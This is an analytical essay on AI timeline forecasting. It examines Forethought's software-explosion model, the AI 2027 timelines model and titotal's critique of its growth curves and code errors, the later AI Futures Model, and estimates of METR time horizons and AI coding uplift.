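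A third commenter argued that an output can only be as accurate as the least accurate input, so an informal guess would have been better than a calculation. This is only partly true of Forethought's results, because the three-year result hardly depends on the limits, which are the worst-supported input. Davidson's rerun is also close to the case the critic asked about. Replacing the factor of 30 with 3 million would raise the upper end of the range by five orders of magnitude, and the rerun raised it by six. With that replacement, the three-year result would therefore stay near 60 per cent, while the ten-year result would rise to somewhere under 30 per cent. With no limits, the ten-year result would be about 60 per cent.

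The calculation probably improved the forecast, mainly by making it testable. An informal guess wouldn't have shown that one result holds up much better than the other.

### Does it mislead readers?

The complaint about presentation is stronger. Davidson said he had used "exactly" to contrast the paper with the earlier one, which had not estimated the size of an explosion, but he agreed that readers could take it as a claim of precision. He also accepted that people expect more evidence from something that looks like an academic paper than from a speculative post. In his defence, he and Houlden warned in the summary that the results depended on very uncertain inputs and that they had little faith in the specific numbers. An earlier draft had more warnings, but reviewers found them excessive.

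He disagreed that the paper contained no evidence about the size of the explosion. For instance, r may already be below 1, and ten years of progress would need efficiency gains far larger than any in the history of machine learning. These are reasons to doubt a very large explosion, but they don't show where the limits are. The critic was right that the paper gives no argument for stopping at 30, and Davidson had largely acknowledged this.

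Davidson removed "exactly" and added a warning before the summary that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence the results. The summary table now describes the distance to limits as "a massive remaining uncertainty", and the section on limits now says that some of the factors could be larger than the upper estimates.

These edits changed the wording but not the numbers. Davidson had said that his range for the limits was too narrow, and when he reran the model, the chance of ten years' progress in one year came out nearer to 30 per cent. The summary still gives about 20 per cent. Warning readers that the figure is uncertain doesn't tell them that he thought it was too low, or roughly by how much. He could have published the rerun next to the original result.

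Forecasters can also sometimes reduce wide uncertainty. Davidson thought that someone could substantially improve his estimate of the limits with a week of reading and interviews. That work would have been worthwhile because the ten-year result depends so heavily on the estimate.

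## The AI 2027 timelines model and the choice of growth curve

Forethought's simulation begins when AI takes over software research, but it doesn't forecast when that will happen. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, tried to date a slightly earlier milestone, when an AI company first has a "superhuman coder". This means an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for each human research engineer, using 5 per cent of its computing power. The supplement's simpler method extended one data series, METR's time horizon, and the result depended heavily on the curve used to extend it.

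### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take a skilled person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks, ran each AI model about eight times per task, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

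probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and k describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is about five times shorter, which implies a k of about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete a ten-hour task about 12 per cent of the time.

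The 50 per cent horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Across 12 leading models, it doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80 per cent horizon doubled at nearly the same rate. At that pace, AI will take about 14 months to go from completing a task half the time to completing it reliably, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

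The growth rate of AI time horizons is more trustworthy than their level. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long, but the doubling time hardly changes. The level also depends on which humans METR times. On a few real problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The tasks are also tidier than real work. Kwa and colleagues scored them for "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a changing environment, and they averaged 3.2 out of 16. They thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

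### From a time horizon to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes. Each then chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and their choices differed about 80-fold.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
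| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance of exponential growth | 45% | 50% |
| Chance of faster-than-exponential growth | 45% | 40% |
| Chance of slower-than-exponential growth | 10% | 10% |
| Speed-up of software research from a superhuman coder | 8.5 (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 (2 to 20) |

The brackets give 80 per cent intervals, and the horizons are in working time, counting 2,000 hours as a year. Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company would probably be enough, but raised the required horizon to ten years because METR's tasks are cleaner and its human testers slower. Jurkovic noted that the human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes when scored the same way as the AI. METR thinks its payment scheme made that figure artificially low.

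The doubling time of 4.5 months is a compromise between METR's seven-month trend since 2019 and a trend of about 3.5 months since 2024, which was based on only seven leading models. In the exponential case, the doubling time stays at 4.5 months. In the faster case, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and in the slower case, 10 per cent more.

AI assistance then speeds up all three curves. The simulation assumes that AI made software research about 1.1 times as fast at the start, and gradually raises this multiplier to 8.5 or 5.5 by the time the superhuman coder arrives. As in Forethought's model, half of AI progress comes from software, and AI assistance doesn't affect the rest. This speedup makes even the "exponential" curve faster than exponential in calendar time. The model also adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about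 one month because companies have better models than they release.

### Why the faster curve reaches infinity

If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction q of the time before it, the total time for endless doublings is

D + Dq + Dq² + … = D / (1 − q)

With D at 4.5 and q at 0.9, the total is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around January 2029. If each doubling takes 5 per cent less time than the last, the total is 90 months and the date is October 2032. If each takes 15 per cent less, the total is 30 months and the date is October 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic fixed the reduction at 10 per cent in every run, although they varied most other inputs.

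The first n doublings take D(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q) months. The table applies this formula before any speed-up from AI-assisted research.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months if exponential | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years (Lifland's upper end) | 23 | 104 | 41 |
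| Infinite | – | Never | 45 |

Lifland and Jurkovic disagree about the time horizon needed for a superhuman coder. Their disagreement shifts the forecast by more than two years on the exponential curve, but by only about eight months on the faster one. Choosing the faster curve therefore makes a very uncertain input matter much less, so the forecast looks more precise without any new evidence about superhuman coders.

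The formula for the infinite total doesn't include the starting horizon. This was one of the main complaints in a long critique of the model published in June 2025 by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. If AI could only do tasks that take a human 15 nanoseconds, the faster curve would reach ten-year tasks in 45 months instead of 37, while the exponential curve would take an extra 13 years.

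*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) argues that the doubling time depends on the level of ability, not the date, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If doublings take 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes and each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, they would have taken about 36 months at a horizon of one millisecond, and growth from there to 15 minutes would have taken 26 years.

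This resolves the paradox, because someone who believes in the curve wouldn't combine a nanosecond horizon with a 4.5-month doubling time. It also shows that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends heavily on the first doubling time, and just as heavily on the 10 per cent rate. Raising the first doubling time from 2.5 to 9 months, the ends of its 80 per cent interval, moves that date from 25 to 90 months away.

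### Several curves through the same points

The shape of the curve could in principle be determined from past data, but there are too few points. For example, METR's 50 per cent horizon doubled 11.7 times in the 74 months between GPT-2 (February 2019) and o3 (April 2025), and the curves below all pass through both points.

| Curve | Doubling time in April 2025 | Largest gap from the exponential, 2019–2025 | One-month tasks | Ten-year tasks | Infinite horizon |
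|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6.3 months | – | Late 2028 | 2032 | Never |
| Each doubling takes 5% less time | 4.5 months | 1.8-fold | Mid-2027 | Early 2029 | Late 2032 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 3 months | 3.4-fold | Mid-2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |

METR's exponential explains at least 96 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. If the horizons are spread evenly over the range, an R² of 0.96 leaves a typical error of about 1.6-fold for each model. Over that range, the 5 per cent curve never differs from the exponential by much more than this, so data from a dozen models can't reliably distinguish the two. Yet by late 2032 the exponential gives a horizon of about 17 working years, while the 5 per cent curve gives an infinite one. The 10 per cent curve fits the data less well, but a forecaster who distrusts the data from the oldest models could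 still defend it.

titotal made the same point by fitting two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They fitted about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI 2027 team agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on their own blog.

Kwa and colleagues considered more flexible curves but rejected them because the extra parameters would probably fit noise. This is a good reason to summarize past growth with an exponential, but a weaker reason to expect exponential growth to continue. They themselves expected automated research to speed up the trend once horizons reached tens of hours.

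### The arguments for a faster curve

Lifland and Jurkovic couldn't choose a growth curve from the data, so they relied mainly on conceptual arguments. One is that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Long projects use the same skills repeatedly, such as planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, so an AI that has learned them for projects of one length should soon manage the next length. titotal doubted this, especially for AI that learns from examples, because there are many more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones.

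The other argument is that exponential growth never reaches an infinite horizon. METR defines a task's length by how long it takes a human, so an AI that can do everything human experts can do, at a high enough success rate, has an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned this argument only tentatively in April, because success rates might keep falling on ever longer tasks. By December, Lifland found it more convincing and thought that 45 per cent had been too little weight for the faster curve.

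The end-point argument is sound, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts. The horizon could grow exponentially up to year-long tasks and faster than exponentially only after that, which would not change the exponential forecast for Jurkovic's 1.5-month threshold. Lifland accepted that this was conceivable but thought such a late, sharp change unlikely.

He also checked the 10 per cent rate against his own intuitions as a programmer. Comparing hour-long with week-long tasks suggested that each doubling takes about 7 per cent less effort than the last. Comparing week-long with year-long tasks suggested 30 per cent. By his own account, the chosen curve therefore accelerates too early and too gently. If the rate is 7 per cent up to one-month tasks and 30 per cent after that, the curve reaches infinity after about 39 months instead of 45, which changes the path much more than the date.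 But these are one person's impressions, and few people have finished enough year-long coding projects to judge.

titotal later raised a harder objection about the far end of the curve. On the median settings, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. Companies couldn't add much computing power, data or staff in that time, and the model counts help from AI researchers separately. The team's best answer is that an AI able to do a thousand-year task has nearly all the skills for a longer one. That may be right, but then the horizon has stopped measuring anything that takes much research to improve, and the curve is a poor guide to how capable AI is at that point.

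The team had suggested in a footnote that the delay between training and release was shrinking, and that allowing for this would make past growth look more like the faster curve. They withdrew the argument after titotal showed that a shrinking delay more naturally makes recent growth look faster than it was.

### What titotal found in the code

The most consequential error was in the speed-up from AI-assisted research. Lifland meant to interpolate the extra speed, which is the multiplier minus 1. If the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, the extra speed grows from 0.1 to 7.5, and its geometric midpoint is about 0.87, giving a multiplier of 1.87. The code instead interpolated the whole multiplier, which gives 3.06 at the same point. The model therefore had AI speeding up research far too much, long before the superhuman coder arrived.

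titotal noticed the problem by running the model backwards. Three years' worth of progress before the start, the faulty formula gives Lifland's multiplier a value of about 0.3, as if AI tools had once cut the speed of software research by two thirds. The intended formula gives 1.01. The correction delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months.

Running the model backwards also tests its curves against METR's past measurements. In titotal's version, the faster curve fitted them badly and the exponential only loosely. After the team fixed the bug, the faster curve fitted well and the exponential fitted worse, especially for the earliest models. The team attributed the good fit largely to luck, since they hadn't checked it before publishing. Nobody had tuned the curve to those measurements, so the fit is some evidence for it, but not much, because curves that imply very different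 futures also fit.

titotal also criticised the second, more complex method, which Lifland preferred. It first estimates when AI will "saturate" RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, by reaching a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. It then adds time for the remaining gaps between the benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases and working without clear feedback.

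Lifland and Jurkovic presented an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, which reached 1.5 in 2026. They had to assume the curve's upper limit, about 2, because it is hard to tell where scores will level off while they are still rising. The simulation used a range of dates that each forecaster entered by hand, rather than this curve. Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's was August 2025 to November 2026. Both ranges appeared in the write-up, but a reader could easily have thought they came from the fitted curve.

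The team defended adjusting a fitted trend by judgement and setting the limit by hand. When titotal estimated the limit from the data, the fit implied that AI had almost stopped improving at a score well below what humans had already achieved, so some judgement was necessary. But the team clarified the text, largely agreed that the RE-Bench step had no point, and dropped it from the model that replaced this one.

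A widely shared graph caused a separate dispute. It showed a single rising curve next to METR's data. The curve was labelled as if each doubling got 15 per cent easier, but the model used 10 per cent, and no run of the model had produced the curve. The team apologised and later found that the graph's code was also faulty. They pointed out that the curve rose faster during 2025 than a typical run, so comparing new AI models with it had, if anything, understated the support for their forecast.

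### What the corrections changed

Peter Johnson, another critic, had already prompted an update in May 2025. Modelling diminishing returns to research better made the largest difference, adding 13 months to the median from the time-horizon method. Lifland also stopped fixing the curve's shape at the start and made the faster curve more likely to begin at longer horizons, which added five months. Letting the 10 per cent rate vary added one month.

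| Lifland's time-horizon method | Median date for a superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 |
| After the May 2025 update | February 2029 |
| After fixing the interpolation as well | November 2029 |

The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes the change as substantial but normal for a young field, and stresses that 2027 remained plausible. That is true, but the median moved by 27 months in eight months of calendar time, and most of the movement came from errors and omissions in the model rather than from news about AI.

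Lifland's all-things-considered forecast in April was 2030, later than the medians of both his methods, because he expected the factors they left out to cause more delay than acceleration. His forecast was closer to the corrected model's result than the original model's result was. This supports his case for combining models with judgement, but it counts against treating the original calculation as stronger evidence than his judgement.

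### Is a "least bad" model good enough?

titotal thought that nobody should base major decisions on a model without strong conceptual support or a good record against data, and declined to offer an alternative forecast. People should instead make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about how soon AI might change the profession, even if they never state a number. "Extreme uncertainty" is too vague to plan around, since it could describe either an equal chance of advanced AI in each of the next thousand years or a one in three chance this decade, and these call for different plans. Where no data exist, he would rather state an intuitive estimate than leave the factor out, because leaving it out amounts to assuming that it has no effect. He called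 the model the "least bad" one available, and argued that modelling combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

This is a good defence of making and publishing forecasts. As with Forethought's model, a critic could find an error because the model was open, and others could also test their own assumptions. In *the practical value of flawed models*, one user describes setting the probability of the faster curve to about zero because it looked suspicious. Lifland reported that, without that curve, the updated model still gave more than a 10 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

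Instead of relying on intuition alone, a forecaster could extend METR's exponential and attach wide error bars. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, calls a straight line on a graph a great place to start. If the doubling time is anywhere from three months (a little faster than the trend since 2024) to seven months (the trend since 2019), then with no other assumptions, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's threshold between October 2027 and early 2031, and Lifland's between May 2029 and late 2034.

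This one-line calculation needs three inputs. Its range, from late 2027 to late 2034, contains the corrected model's median of November 2029. It also makes clear that the two main uncertainties are how fast the horizon is growing and how long it needs to be. The original model's median, August 2027, falls just before this range, and a forecaster who had started from the simple trend would at least have asked why the model's date was earlier.

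The simple trend probably gives dates that are too late, because it leaves out AI speeding up research, which nearly everyone in this debate expects to matter. A simple method can also easily look too certain. METR's published 80 per cent interval for one-month tasks was only about two years wide because it excluded changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues considered the main sources of uncertainty.

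It is better to use the simple trend as a baseline and report how each addition changes it. Help from AI researchers should be included because it has a clear mechanism and some evidence behind it. A particular faster curve has much less support, so it belongs in a separate scenario, where readers can see that it brings Lifland's ten-year threshold forward by three years.

### What later measurements showed

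GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80 per cent horizon of 26 minutes. Both the exponential and the faster curve give about 29 minutes for that date, so the result couldn't distinguish between them. It also didn't settle the doubling time. Counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February gives about seven months. Counting from 1 April, when their simulation began, the team got about four months, but they had entered the interval as 3.2 months instead of 4.2, and the correct figure is about 5.3. In December they put their median doubling time at 5.5 to 6 months, longer than their initial 4.5.

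Growth has since been faster than on either curve. At METR's three-month doubling time since 2024, a 15-minute horizon in April 2025 would have grown to about 10 hours by August 2026. The faster curve gives 4.5 hours and the exponential gives 3 hours, both before any speed-up from AI-assisted research. Lifland and Jurkovic were therefore right to give weight to the recent trend, and forecasters who kept to the seven-month average underestimated growth.

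The shape of the growth curve is still undecided. Eight doublings in 24 months could mean a steady three months each, or a fall from 4.2 months for the first to 2 months for the last, as on the 10 per cent curve. The average is the same in both cases, and estimating how the doubling time changes within the period takes many accurately measured models. Longer horizons are also harder to measure accurately, because METR needs tasks that people have completed and that AI sometimes fails. The longest task in the 2025 set took about 30 hours. Lifland's threshold is more than 600 times longer, and the curves differ most over that unmeasured range.

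## The AI Futures Model and the choice of what to extrapolate

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 timelines model with a larger one that also simulates takeoff. The first version, introduced in the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), still used METR's time horizon to predict when AI would automate coding. By August 2026 the team preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work.

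### Three stages

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder (AC), an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI. To estimate when it would arrive, the team extended METR's trend to the horizon they thought such an AI would need, and calculated the effective compute that implied. Before then, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve, and the extra coding labour speeds up software research. Labour and computing power for experiments have an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, within the range that Davidson thought most likely.

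The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Besides coding skill, this requires what the team calls research taste, which is good judgement about which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what the results mean. An AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment, so taste still helps when computing power is scarce.

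In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The fastest takeoffs come from a loop in which better taste produces better software, which has better taste. With Lifland's median settings, this loop isn't quite strong enough to accelerate by itself. Each doubling of software makes further research about 24 per cent harder but improves taste by only about 19 per cent, so each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the last. That corresponds to an r of about 0.8, compared with Forethought's 1.2. The doublings get faster in 38 per cent of simulations. Takeoff can still be quick in the others because computing power keeps growing in the model.

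### What the team measured and what it guessed

The model has 33 parameters. AI Futures Project says that only some have empirical support and calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

METR's horizons and their doubling time are measured, as are recent growth rates for computing power and software efficiency. The evidence for how fast AI's taste improves is indirect, and comes from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. But how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is close to unknown, with a 90 per cent range of 2 to 201 times.

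The horizon that an Automated Coder needs is also a guess. Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, put it at 3 years of human work and Lifland at about 125 years. It isn't clear what a horizon that long means. METR (2026) points out that its test tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. An AI with a three-year horizon might need a manager's regular feedback, as a person would, or it might work alone, and the tests can't distinguish these cases. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

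The shape of the curve matters at least as much as the threshold. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa notes that changing one parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon becomes, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found that switching to a plain exponential, with his other settings unchanged, moved his own date from 2029 to 2034.

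### Why the date moved back by three to five years

With median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 with its faster-than-exponential curve and in September 2028 with its exponential one. The new model predicts December 2031. The team broke down the roughly five-year difference between the January 2027 and December 2031 dates as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
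|---|---|
| Revised parameters, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of this comes from AI's 80 per cent horizon growing more slowly than the old settings predicted. Most of the rest comes from the equations. The two-year item, for example, includes the interpolation error and the poor treatment of diminishing returns, both of which the team had already corrected in the old model.

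The forecasters' views moved less than their model did. Lifland's median for full coding automation went from 2030 to mid-2032 and Kokotajlo's from 2028 to 2030, although the milestone also changed slightly. Newspapers covered the new model as a retreat by the forecasters, and the AI Futures Project complained of substantial errors in that coverage in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

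### Back towards earlier dates in April 2026

Three months later, the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland's starting point of early 2032 was slightly earlier than the date he had given in December.

This time the estimates changed mostly because of new data. METR had released a new version of its measurements that showed a faster trend, and the new models Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the rapid growth seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

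Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, this moves the forecast about six months earlier, or less if the doublings are speeding up. Lifland's forecast moved at least as far, and the update mentions no change to his threshold, so the faster trend probably mattered more. Still, a forecaster who lowers the threshold because a model is impressive may be counting the same evidence twice, since that model's score had already made the trend faster.

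### Extrapolating uplift instead

Kokotajlo wrote in December that uplift would be a much better trend to extend if someone had the data. In August the team extended it anyway. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adds two ways to anchor the model, meaning to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, one based on coding uplift and the other on company revenue. Each forecaster then weights these two and the time horizon to get an overall date.

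They also give a version of the uplift method that fits on one line. Uplift is 1 when AI gives no help, so the quantity to extend is uplift minus 1, the extra speed. Let u be uplift now, D the doubling time of u − 1, and U the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives. The wait is then

D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were 2x for uplift now, 5 months for the doubling time and 20x for the threshold. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, uplift reaches the threshold in 21 months, in May 2028.

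| Uplift now | Doubling time | Threshold | Doublings | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.7x | 5 months | 20x | 4.8 | 24 | August 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
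| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The uplift threshold is 32x in the full model, but Kokotajlo chose 20x because the model ignores the option of having AI do some tasks inefficiently. Choosing between them shifts the date by less than four months, whereas choosing between time horizons of 3 and 125 years shifts it by about 21 months (more than five doublings at four months each). That difference is the best argument for extrapolating uplift instead of time horizon. An Automated Coder does all of a company's coding, so its uplift has to be large, and people can reason about how large. They have much less to go on when asked how many years of work its time horizon should cover.

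Kwa's model from February 2026 helps to explain why the extra speed might grow exponentially. It has eight parameters, took about 15 hours to build and write up, and doesn't use the time horizon at all. If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly, uplift is 1/(1 − f), the minimum gain in Davidson's 2023 formula, and

uplift − 1 = f/(1 − f)

The right-hand side is the odds that AI can do a task picked at random. Kwa assumes that f follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, so the odds grow exponentially with that logarithm. If effective compute grows at a steady percentage rate, the extra speed doubles at regular intervals.

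This also gives a rough check on Kokotajlo's estimate of a five-month doubling time. In Kwa's model, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year at the start of 2026, and he guesses that going from 50 to 73 per cent automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much compute. Those figures imply a doubling time of 5 to 14 months, so Kokotajlo's estimate is at the fast end. At 14 months, a 20x uplift would take about five years. Kwa's median for automating 99 per cent of AI research and development was 2032, although he made several deliberately conservative assumptions and didn't put much weight on the exact date.

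The AI Futures Model sets the upper limit of the logistic curve at 105 per cent instead of 100, so that AI eventually automates every coding task. Uplift then grows faster than exponentially as automation nears completion. For most of the period before that, the trend is close to exponential, and the forecast depends less on the exact shape of the curve than it did when extrapolating the time horizon.

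### Where the figure of 2x comes from

Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgement that combines several sources, which range from 1.04x to 4x.

The low figures come from an experiment in which METR (2026) recruited 57 experienced open-source developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Ten of the developers had taken part in a similar study in early 2025, when tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. In the new study, which began in August 2025, tasks took those ten 18 per cent less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2x. The 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less time, an uplift of 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

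METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest AI users did not take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this selection worse. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for it. Its assumptions deliberately favour a large effect and raise the overall speed-up from 6 to about 20 per cent.

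The study is also out of date as an estimate for August 2026. If the extra speed doubles every five months, 1.2x in November 2025 would have become 1.7x nine months later. Entering 1.2x as today's value, which gives a wait of 33 months, ignores the growth built into the formula.

The high figure comes from a 2026 survey in which Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Claude Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI. The geometric mean was about 4x, with a wide spread. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's first study, developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down. When Anthropic followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind.

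In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt objects that nobody outside the company knows what the survey asked. Uplift can mean that everyone works several times as fast (serial uplift), or that the company has several times as many people (parallel uplift), which is worth less. It can also mean how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, but that figure is inflated if people used AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

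In the AI Futures Model, serial uplift is roughly the square root of parallel uplift, so having twice as many engineers is like having the same engineers work 1.4 times as fast. If the 2x were parallel and the 20x threshold serial, the wait would be 28 months instead of 21.

Greenblatt's own estimates in April, which he gave with low confidence, were 1.55x for serial uplift across all research work and 1.75x for research engineering. If the true figure had been 4x, his median wait for an Automated Coder would have fallen from four years to about 1.3. The August update cites a later private estimate from him of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, so the figure for coding alone is presumably higher. This estimate is one person's judgement, and readers can't examine the reasoning behind it.

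The doubling time depends even more heavily on surveys. The speedup reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The extra speed therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25x to 3x, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in Anthropic's models, so the team treated the rise as if it had taken about a year, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened this to 5 months, deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who suspected slower growth. If the jump was the start of a faster trend instead of a one-off, the doubling time would be two months and the wait would be under nine months.

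Kokotajlo reasons that staff who always exaggerate don't distort the growth rate. That is true if they overstate the extra speed they get from AI tools by a constant factor, but not if early users underrated the tools and later users overrated them. Two surveys aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

A backward projection is a weak test of the whole curve. Kokotajlo's medians imply an uplift of about 1.3x in November 2025, within METR's wide interval for its returning developers. They imply 1.1x for April 2025, but METR measured a slowdown then. Exponential growth in uplift minus 1 cannot fit a slowdown, because that quantity is then negative. Staff at AI companies may have gained more than open-source developers did, but in that case METR's studies provide little evidence about the quantity that the model extends.

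### Inferring uplift from code

Kwa (2026) tried to avoid asking people. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that code and other work combine with an elasticity of 1. Their total output then rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

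The elasticity is unknown, but the estimated uplift hardly depends on it. If the elasticity is 0.5, researchers would have moved most of their time to other work, so coding must have become 23 times as fast to explain the extra code, and uplift is 2.75x. If it is 2, coding is only 4.8 times as fast but takes up 83 per cent of their time, and uplift is 2.91x. The two estimates are close because the quantity of code already reflects how people chose to spend their time, and partly because of a coincidence in the algebra when output rises about eightfold.

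The share of time spent coding matters far more. Kwa fixed it at half, roughly the median guess of people he asked. The same formula gives 1.9x at 30 per cent and 4.3x at 70 per cent.

A line of code from AI may also be worth less than one from a person. In METR's first study, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same work, Kwa's estimate falls to around 2x. Some of the new code is barely useful, and some exists because working with coding agents is fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5x and says others at METR disagree.

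This is uplift for a researcher's whole job, while Kokotajlo's formula takes uplift for coding alone. With an elasticity of 1, coding would be eight times as fast, and the formula would put an Automated Coder only seven months away. Kwa's more detailed version shows why using that eightfold speedup would be a mistake. It assumes AI helps less with high-stakes code, so routine coding becomes 9 to 45 times as fast and high-stakes coding only 2 to 4 times. An Automated Coder has to do both, so the high-stakes figure, which is near Kokotajlo's 2x, is a better guide to how close it is.

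### Revenue, and whether three anchors are better than one

The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which currently rises by about 15 points a year. The team extends this relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just built an Automated Coder, which is also a guess. They assume revenue will grow more slowly than it has so far, with medians of five to seven times a year. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

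Kokotajlo was struck that his three anchors gave nearly the same date. He had chosen the inputs without working out what they implied, so their agreement made him somewhat more confident. He also mentioned a fourth method, which compares the pace of real events with the AI 2027 scenario. Events had moved about 75 per cent as fast as in the scenario, which would put an Automated Coder in mid-2027, or in early 2028 if the true pace was closer to 60 per cent.

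I would expect some agreement even if the methods carried little information.

 

Someone who already expects coding to be automated around 2028 is likely to choose a current uplift, a growth rate and a threshold that together give about that date, even without doing any arithmetic. The team admits it may have had this bias, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs. Each method sets the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, but all three use the same projections of computing power and software progress to turn that into a date, so their dates move together if spending on chips slows down.

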